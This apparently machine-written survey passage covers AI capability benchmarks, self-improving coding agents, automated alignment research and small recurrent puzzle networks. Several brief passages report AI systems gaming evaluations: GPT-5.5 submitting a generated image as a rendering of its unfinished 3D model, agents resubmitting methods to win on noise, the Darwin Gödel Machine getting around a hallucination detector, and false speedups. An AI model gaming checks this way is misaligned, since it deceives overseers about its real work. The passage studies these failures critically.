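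Figures from inside AI companies suggest that ordinary technical work is harder too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for running the company's models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with horizons estimated from models' general benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

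The 12-minute and 46% figures can both be right if success on real work depends only weakly on task length. An agent might fail a short task because nobody told it about an unusual file, then finish a long one that is mostly routine. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. These figures still reflect everyday use of AI better than results on tasks chosen to be easy to score, but they cover only research and software work at AI companies.

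### Tests on paid work

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of jobs. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes a test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing and film editing, in nine sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer or call a tie.

TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% when OpenAI launched GDPval in 2025, while GPT-5 had 38.8%. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. OpenAI later reported that the best model scored about 74%, counting ties.

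More recent rankings come from the company Artificial Analysis, which adapted the test and rates models with Elo scores. Its *All evaluations* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, nine points ahead of the next model. That lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the top two are practically tied. The ratings compare models only with each other, so they do not show how often a model matches a professional.

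AI systems score much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and game development. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

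When the index launched, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, or 38 of 240, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. No later result has been published, although Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable.

The scores differ so much partly because the tasks are different. Many GDPval tasks require a document or spreadsheet, which language models can produce directly. A Remote Labor Index project may require a 3D model of a ring, accurate drawings of it and realistic pictures, all consistent with each other. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that held the stone were too crude for professional work.

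On this index, the models succeeded about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a skilled person but too hard for current models, yet they can finish in minutes some programming that would take a person hours. A time horizon would therefore mean very little for this kind of work.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. After adjustment, the agent's overall pass rate matched the human judges' on older models. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the true rate. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator and submitted it as a rendering of its unfinished 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D modeling software. Developers who used such a judge as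 a source of reward would be training their models to submit fake renderings.

Even a perfect score on either test would not show that a system can do most jobs, because the tests leave out much of the work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An architect also has to find out what the client wants, deal with the builder and change the plans when the budget falls.

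These tests can't show how much of the improvement came from practice at mathematics and code, because developers have also improved pretraining and the software around their models, and can train directly on office tasks. The experiment by Huan and colleagues and the comparison between R1's stages are better evidence of transfer, though they cover a much narrower range of tasks.

### Where ability is still uneven

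AI has improved fairly evenly on written work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US government's descriptions of jobs. They found that AI improved gradually across most of the tasks, with little sign of it suddenly mastering one narrow group while others stood still. This counts against the idea that models are advancing only where a program can check the answer, although the study included only tasks that a language model could plausibly help with.

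A new model can also do worse than its predecessor on some tasks. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it led on a test of business workflows but scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the GDPval adaptation. At that gap, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped working too early.

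Tasks that depend on judgment remain difficult for models. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

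## Coding agents that improve themselves

Much of a modern AI system is ordinary software, so a model that can write programs can also rewrite parts of the system it runs in. A coding agent is a language model plus a harness, the software that lets the model open files, edit them and run commands. If the agent improves its own harness, it may become a better programmer and then make better improvements. Lenat hoped Eurisko would improve itself in a similar way, and Yudkowsky's seed AI would keep improving itself to human level and beyond.

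### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about changes to a practical AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or replace whole files. It then repeats five steps:

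1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent with a high score has a better chance, and one that already has many children has a worse chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature for its harness.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and gives promising agents more tasks.
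5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from Python projects, and solving one may require changes to several files. Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. One run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks.

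The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search. It scored lower on the full benchmark because picking the best of 80 agents on a small set of tasks partly rewards luck. The SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks used in the search, so it is probably somewhat too high.

Most of the new features were practical. The agents learned to view only certain lines of a file and to replace an exact piece of text. They also started making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best one.

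Two ablations tested which parts of the method mattered. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so later agents never used their improved skills to improve others. Scores rose early and then levelled off. This is the best evidence that the system was bootstrapping, meaning that agents that were better at programming also produced better successors. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, and one bad edit made later progress harder. Keeping an archive of earlier agents helped because the path to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

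### What carried over and what stayed fixed

Zhang and colleagues also tested the improved agents in settings that the search had not used.

| Benchmark used in the search | Tested on | Starting agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark and model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
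| SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent from the SWE-bench search did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent from the Polyglot search. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, perhaps because Polyglot gives little practice at changing several files in a large project. The agent from a separate search that used only Python tasks also did well in other programming languages. These tests all measure programming, so they do not show whether the agents improved at anything else.

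The language model's parameters stayed the same throughout, so the agents could only get better at using the model they had. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the best agent's score by another 9.5 points without further search. The rules for choosing parents and the tests that scored the agents were also fixed. A program that can edit its score can raise it without improving, and Lenat eventually had to protect part of Eurisko's code from its own rules for a similar reason.

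SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful measure of leading models. OpenAI stopped using it in 2026, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* cites flawed tests and leaks into training data. This makes the 50% score hard to interpret. The improvement from 20% with the simpler harness is more credible, because both scores came from the same model, which had the same chance to memorize answers. Scores also rose on Polyglot, which is less likely to be in training data.

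### AlphaEvolve and Google's computing bill

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves whatever program its user chooses instead of its own harness. The user supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve then draws earlier programs from a database, language models write changed versions, and the evaluator runs and scores them. Only the best correct programs enter the database. AlphaEvolve also tries to keep programs that differ in length or complexity, so that the search does not settle too early on variations of one idea. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations.

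Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A poor assignment can fill a machine's memory while most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve wrote rules for assigning jobs, and a simulator scored them on past workloads. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the best rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to divide up some of the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini. According to the same report, this made those multiplications 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% speedup reduces an operation's time by about 19%, so these multiplications must take up about 5% of training time.

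Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's candidate programs, so in this case the system helped to train its successors. But the effect on them would be tiny. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to early transformers, 1% more computation lowers the avoidable part of a model's loss by about 0.09%. A 1% gain in computation could save Google a lot of money without making the next version of AlphaEvolve noticeably better.

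People still do much of the work of defining the goal. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting how the system rewarded solutions. Similarly, someone who wants a better bridge may have to discover that the evaluator leaves out the cost of steel.

### ASI-Arch and the search for new architectures

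A more ambitious loop would search for new architectures, which might improve AI much more than faster training code. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system built to do this for linear attention, a family of designs whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The search started from DeltaNet, an existing design in that family.

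ASI-Arch uses language models in several roles. One proposes a change and writes the code, drawing on earlier experiments and a database of about 100 research papers. Others train the new design, fix its errors and analyse the results. Each design's fitness is the average of its scores for improvement in loss, improvement on benchmarks, and qualities such as novelty and elegance, which a language model rates. To save computation, Xu and colleagues tested most designs only in very small models.

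| Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 counted as state of the art |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | Average scores 0.07 to 0.97 points above DeltaNet |

The paper's original title, as cited in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), was "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". The results don't support that comparison. AlphaGo beat a world champion, while the best of these designs beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on a 100-point scale. Xu and colleagues point out that this is nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, the strongest human design they tested. But Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet in the same tests, and differences of this size could easily be noise.

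Much of the gain also came from tests that ASI-Arch had used during its search. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those tests, but by only 0.25 on six new ones. In training, the five finalists used 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second, so DeltaNet could have trained on considerably more text in the same time.

Xu and colleagues found that the number of discoveries grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. This is weaker evidence of progress than it sounds, because each discovery only had to beat a fixed standard, so the count could rise even if later discoveries were no better than earlier ones. However, losses and benchmark scores did continue to improve during the search.

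The language model's opinion is a weak point too, especially because it had more influence late in the search. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* found that small changes to the setup of such a test can produce very different verdicts. ASI-Arch relied mostly on existing ideas. Another language model traced 51.7% of the design components to the human papers and 38.2% to earlier experiments, and classed 10.1% as original. The original share was lower among the 105 best designs, at 6.6%.

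The most encouraging result is that some lessons also worked on other architectures. Xu and colleagues had the system turn patterns from the best designs into general rules, then apply them to three other efficient architectures. Average scores rose by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points, with the largest gain in the design most similar to DeltaNet.

None of this shows whether ASI-Arch has found an architecture like the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with model size. Xu and colleagues trained only five designs at sizes above 340 million parameters, and compared them with other efficient architectures instead of a standard transformer.

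### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents can also change how another model behaves by training it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to mitigate in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

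Five agents worked on each problem at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the trained model for scoring. The agents could see and build on one another's results, and they continued for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data for training.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

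closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

If a model starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1, it has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by training for only one test.

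The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the researchers had agents optimize only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests mattered.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct contest. The agents' advantage was trying far more ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

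As a side effect, training made the models worse at following exact instructions in all ten cases, according to Chen, Wen and Kirchner's longer account of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In five of them, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. A check was supposed to reject methods that damaged the model's general abilities, but it used too few questions to reliably catch drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

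The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), according to a monitor. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score through random variation. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating.

Another experiment came closer to AI improving its own successors. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated test of its behavior, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The test covered the same ten failures Sonnet was trying to fix, so it did not measure alignment in general.

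In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that after 800 combined hours of work, costing about $18,000, the agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained with correct answers. This problem also had a single score that the agents could raise by trial and error.

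### Judging which research is worth doing

In all of these projects, people chose the problems and how to score the solutions. To automate research fully, AI would also have to decide what is worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by showing models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. Experienced researchers had already scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs in which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

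The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so even Fable 5's result is close to what guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general tests of AI agents.

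Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69%. If those pairs are among the 92 pairs, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models put too much weight on how directly each one answers it.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may sometimes be wrong, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models' proposals, written from research available in 2025, with what scientists published the following year. The models matched the scientists on broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. However, an idea that nobody published could still have been good.

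Models do much better at choosing experiments once someone has given them a problem. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs experiments for one of eight AI research tasks, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to plan the next ones. The best human experts needed 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores, although this estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

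The two results are compatible because in TasteVal the model can correct a bad guess after seeing a bad experimental result, whereas in TASTE it has to predict the value of work that nobody has done. The most important safety questions may be like those in TASTE. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research on such questions could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

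### How far the loops have gone

Newer agents have made larger gains than the Darwin Gödel Machine, mostly by improving the same part of the system. *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes an agent called ELITE that raised its score on the harder SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing its underlying model. AIDE², from the startup Weco, spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and found seven improvements. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), a review of such systems by the Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, reports that the rewritten agent beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years.

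Both systems still needed a trustworthy score. The same review says that AIDE² produced some false speedups, and that the Darwin Gödel Machine got around a detector in a side experiment on reducing false statements. Hidden tests worked better than telling the agents not to cheat. Checking also accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement in one study that 虎嗅网 cites.

Some researchers have begun to let models change their own parameters. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, also described in 虎嗅网's survey, a model with 27 billion parameters improved by 6.6 points on mathematics problems it had not seen, with gains in eight consecutive rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. This is some evidence against the idea that a small system could start the process by itself, though the experiment tested only one method.

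Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, some systems can edit the procedure that produces their improvements. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites one, called Hyperagents, that made gains in several fields. Still, Wen's survey of the area, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that nobody has yet demonstrated self-improvement that is unrestricted or reliably accelerates.

AI seems to be speeding up research inside at least one company. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) summarizes METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal data. Most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 and 3 times also plausible. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but were much less sure of this. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic removed the most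 useful evidence from the published report, as *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out.

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Agents can practise on these tasks and companies can easily measure them, so progress on them may be faster than progress on the rest of a job. An agent that doubles its score at fixing software may be no better at deciding which software people need. Finding out would require a separate test that developers don't use in the agents' self-improvement process.

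## Small recurrent networks on visual puzzles

ASI-Arch's best architectures were minor variations on an existing one, but human researchers have tried small networks that work quite differently from language models. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented a network with 27 million parameters, less than a six-thousandth of GPT-3's size, that beat several leading language models on ARC-AGI-1. They called it a "transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems".

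Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, developed the network, and discussions of it on X drew over four million views. ARC Prize then ran its own test of the model and found that the new architecture contributed little to most of the score.

### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a limited amount of computation before each token it writes. Language models can do more computation by writing out their reasoning, because each new token requires another pass through the layers. Wang and colleagues call this a crutch, since one wrong step can ruin everything after it. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) instead repeats its computation internally, then fills in the whole answer grid at once.

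HRM has two modules, each a small four-layer transformer. The fast module, f_L, updates its working state z_L at every step:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x).

Here x is the puzzle's input and z_H is the working state of the slow module, f_H. The slow module updates its state only after the fast one has taken T steps:

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).

With T = 2 and two cycles, the order is fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. A network that keeps repeating one step tends to settle quickly, and more repetition then changes nothing. In HRM, each slow update gives the fast module a new problem. Wang and colleagues took the idea from the brain, where slower regions guide faster ones.

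These six module runs make up one pass, which ends with a complete answer. An outer loop runs up to 16 passes, starting each new one from the working states of the previous one. During training, a program compares every pass's answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters, so the network learns to improve answers that are partly wrong. Sixteen passes of six four-layer runs amount to 384 layers of computation, although the two modules together contain only eight layers.

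HRM also learns when to stop. After each pass, it estimates the value of stopping and of continuing. Stopping is worth 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if wrong. Continuing is worth as much as the better option after the next pass. If the model estimates 0.6 for stopping and 0.9 for continuing, it continues. Stopping early saves a lot of computation in training, because easy puzzles need few passes.

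After training on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, HRM solved 55% of new ones. It also found the shortest path through 74.5% of large mazes. The language models in the comparison solved none of either. Wang and colleagues also report nearly perfect Sudoku results after training on 3.8 million puzzles. They measured the Sudokus' difficulty with an ordinary program that solves them by guessing and backtracking. A network that learns such a search is interesting, but people have been able to program one for decades.

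The claim about general reasoning therefore depended mostly on ARC-AGI-1, where every puzzle has a different rule. HRM scored 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

### The ARC Prize audit

In August 2025, ARC Prize published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which reports HRM's results on 100 semi-private tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and 120 from ARC-AGI-2. HRM scored 32% on the first set, below the 41% claimed for public tasks, and 2% on the second.

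ARC Prize considered 32% impressive for such a small model but did not count 2% as meaningful progress. The nine-point drop was on the high side of normal variation, partly because nobody had matched the public and hidden tasks for difficulty. ARC Prize would have expected a score of about 10% or less if HRM had simply overfitted to the public tasks.

Wang and colleagues had compared HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored 21%. But HRM differed from that transformer in two ways, the two-speed modules and the outer loop, so the comparison could not show which one mattered. ARC Prize tested them separately:

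- **The modules.** ARC Prize replaced them with an ordinary transformer of about 27 million parameters and kept the outer loop. The score came within about 5 points of HRM's, even though nobody had tuned the transformer. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.
- **The outer loop.** Allowing one refinement of the first answer raised the score by 13 points. Going from one pass to eight doubled it.

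The loop mattered most during training. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 passes and another with only one, then gave each a single pass at test time. The model trained with more passes scored more than 15 points higher, evidently because learning to correct its answers had also improved its first answers.

Later work also credits repetition rather than HRM's two speeds. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that simpler recurrent transformers, like HRM, got closer to the solution over 16 steps, while a plain transformer stayed at more than 30 wrong cells. This fits the audit, because the transformer that ARC Prize swapped in was also recurrent, since it still ran inside the outer loop.

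### Training on the test puzzles' examples

The largest part of HRM's score came from its training data. Wang and colleagues trained it on example pairs from 960 tasks: 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, 160 tasks from the related ConceptARC collection, and the 400 evaluation tasks themselves. The training data did not include the test answers, so this was not a leak, but HRM's parameters had already adjusted to each puzzle's rule before the test began.

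To measure the effect of training on other puzzles, ARC Prize left out those 560 tasks and trained HRM only on the examples from the evaluation tasks. It still scored 31%, so the other puzzles had contributed only about 10 points to its original score.

This is a form of test-time training. The winners of the 2025 ARC Prize competition also used it, but they started from pretrained models, whereas HRM started from random parameters. Chollet and colleagues group HRM with other "zero-pretraining" methods, the smallest of which is CompressARC. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. ARC Prize guessed that HRM would score about the same, 21%, if it also had to learn each puzzle separately, but did not have time to test this.

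Test-time training explains how such small networks can compete with language models on these puzzles. HRM needs only enough parameters to encode the rules of the few hundred puzzles it will be tested on, while a language model needs parameters for French, chemistry and everything else people might ask about.

It also makes the comparison with o3-mini less informative. The language models received each puzzle's examples only in the prompt, and their parameters stayed fixed. HRM trained for hours on altered versions of those examples, and ARC Prize's run cost $1.48 per task because it included this training. Language models also improve when trained this way. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), temporarily changing a language model's parameters works better on ARC-like tasks than only giving it examples in the prompt.

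HRM still deserves some credit by Chollet's measure of intelligence, since it learned each new rule from about three examples without having read any text. But its designers rotated, flipped and recolored the grids to make up to 1,000 versions of each puzzle. ARC Prize found that 300 versions worked almost as well and that even 30 came within 4% of the best result, but that some alteration was essential. The designers therefore had to know in advance which changes would leave a puzzle's logic intact. That is easy for colored grids, but much harder for a contract or a medical case, where changing one word may change the right answer.

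### Why HRM cannot take on a new puzzle

HRM splits each puzzle into separate input-output pairs, so it never processes the examples together, as a person would. It gives each pair an identifier that records the puzzle and how the designers altered it. The model receives only an input grid and an identifier. During training, it learns a list of numbers for each identifier, and those numbers come to represent the puzzle's rule.

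Suppose identifier 17 belongs to a puzzle about flipping shapes, and identifier 18 to one about keeping only the largest shape. Given a grid and the number 17, the trained model flips the shapes. Given the same grid and the number 18, it should keep only the largest one. A new puzzle has no trained identifier, and its input grid does not show which rule to apply. Someone has to add an identifier and train the model on the new puzzle's examples before it can attempt the puzzle.

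ARC Prize called this a major limitation and asked Wang and colleagues about it. They replied that letting the model read the examples directly would be a complex engineering problem. They said this had worked well in earlier versions with larger ARC-like datasets, but that identifiers did much better on a dataset as small as ARC. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments. The reply is plausible, but it also means that HRM's best score depended on giving up the ability to learn a new puzzle just by reading its examples.

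### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, removed much of HRM's design and got better results. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer y and a set of working notes z. It updates the notes six times and then the answer once:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z).

The same network f does both jobs. Its input includes the puzzle x only for the first, and this difference determines which job it does. TRM runs this sequence three times per pass, for up to 16 passes. The paper won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

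| Percentage solved | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 27 million parameters | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM, 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention, 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention, 5 to 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

The ARC scores are for public tasks. By comparison, a system built around the language model Grok 4 had reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1.

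The last two rows bear most directly on whether one small design can do everything. Attention lets a network vary which cells it compares. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced it with fixed connections between positions, which raised the Sudoku score by almost 13 points and reduced the maze score to zero. Fixed connections probably suit Sudoku because the same cells always constrain one another, whereas every maze has a different layout. Each kind of puzzle also had its own training run, as each game did with AlphaZero.

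Jolicoeur-Martineau also found a problem in HRM's training. To save memory, HRM traced errors back through only the last two of its six module runs. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut with a theorem that applies once the working states have stopped changing, but HRM's states were still changing when it used the shortcut. In TRM, tracing errors back through a full sequence of updates raised Sudoku accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%, the largest gain in the ablations. Using one network for both jobs instead of two raised accuracy from 82.4% to 87.4%.

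Larger networks did worse, probably because they can more easily memorize 1,000 training puzzles and so overfit. A four-layer network scored 79.5% on Sudoku, with fewer repetitions to keep the total computation similar. Small size therefore probably helped because data was scarce, which gives little reason to expect a small network to manage the whole range of human work. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that overfitting also explains why repetition works better than a bigger network, but has no theory to support this.

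Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a version of TRM that ARC Prize had trained. It solved 40% of the 400 public evaluation tasks. When they replaced each puzzle's identifier with a blank or random one, it solved none, so TRM has the same main limitation as HRM.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that TRM depended less on long internal reasoning than one would expect from its design. It scored 38.25% after its first round of computation, and later rounds added only about two points. Voting helped more than the later rounds did. TRM normally solves 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and submits the most common answers. With a single attempt at the original puzzle, its score fell to 29.25%.

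Neither HRM nor TRM can produce more than one answer to a question, a limit that Jolicoeur-Martineau acknowledges. A Sudoku has only one solution, but there are many good ways to answer a letter or design a kitchen.

### BDH-CQ and learning from examples on sight

BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway, can attempt a new puzzle without retraining. It builds on Dragon Hatchling (BDH), the company's 2025 architecture for language and other sequences. Dragon Hatchling keeps a running memory of associations and updates it as each new item arrives, whereas a transformer looks back through everything it has read. Its designers took two ideas from the brain, persistent memory and having only a few artificial neurons active at once.

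Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a version for visual puzzles with 150 million parameters. It first reads the puzzle's K examples one at a time. Each example D_t changes the memory S:

S_t = U(S_{t−1}, D_t).

In the simplest case, the model just adds something to the memory for each example, so S_t = S_{t−1} + U(D_t). It then combines the finished memory with the test grid x* to set up a workspace H, improves the workspace R times, and turns the result into an answer ŷ:

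H_0 = E(x*, S_K)

H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S_K), for r = 0, …, R − 1

ŷ = G(H_R).

The parameters of U, E, F and G stay fixed throughout. If three examples show shapes moving to the right-hand edge, that rule must be stored in S, because nothing else in the model changes from one puzzle to the next. GPT-3 learns from examples in its prompt in a similar way, but BDH-CQ reasons in H without outputting its reasoning as text.

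BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, or 29.5%. HRM solved 40.3% of the same tasks, but BDH-CQ had not trained on their examples. BDH-CQ also did not depend on labels, since it solved 95 of 160 ConceptARC puzzles with their original names and 96 after the evaluators replaced the names with meaningless codes and mixed up the puzzles' order.

Engdahl and colleagues trained BDH-CQ on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, several large public collections of ARC-style puzzles and some private ones. Its score is therefore evidence that training on some grid puzzles transfers to others. The training data also included ConceptARC, so BDH-CQ's 59% on that collection is weak evidence of how well it would do on unfamiliar puzzles.

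### What a puzzle costs

The most striking claim for BDH-CQ is its price. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on one Nvidia H200 chip. At $3 an hour, that comes to

0.85 × $3 / 3,600 ≈ $0.0007.

Engdahl and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2% on its low setting for $0.04 per task. OpenAI has since cut Luna's price by 80%, which leaves BDH-CQ about 11 times cheaper. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the cost of BDH-CQ's standard setting at $0.00265 per task for the same 118 solved puzzles, and they do not explain the difference. At that cost, BDH-CQ would be only about three times cheaper than Luna.

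The comparison also sets the cost of renting a chip for a specialized model against the price OpenAI charges for a general one, and it excludes training costs. Even so, learning and applying a new rule for a fraction of a cent is very cheap compared with HRM's $1.48.

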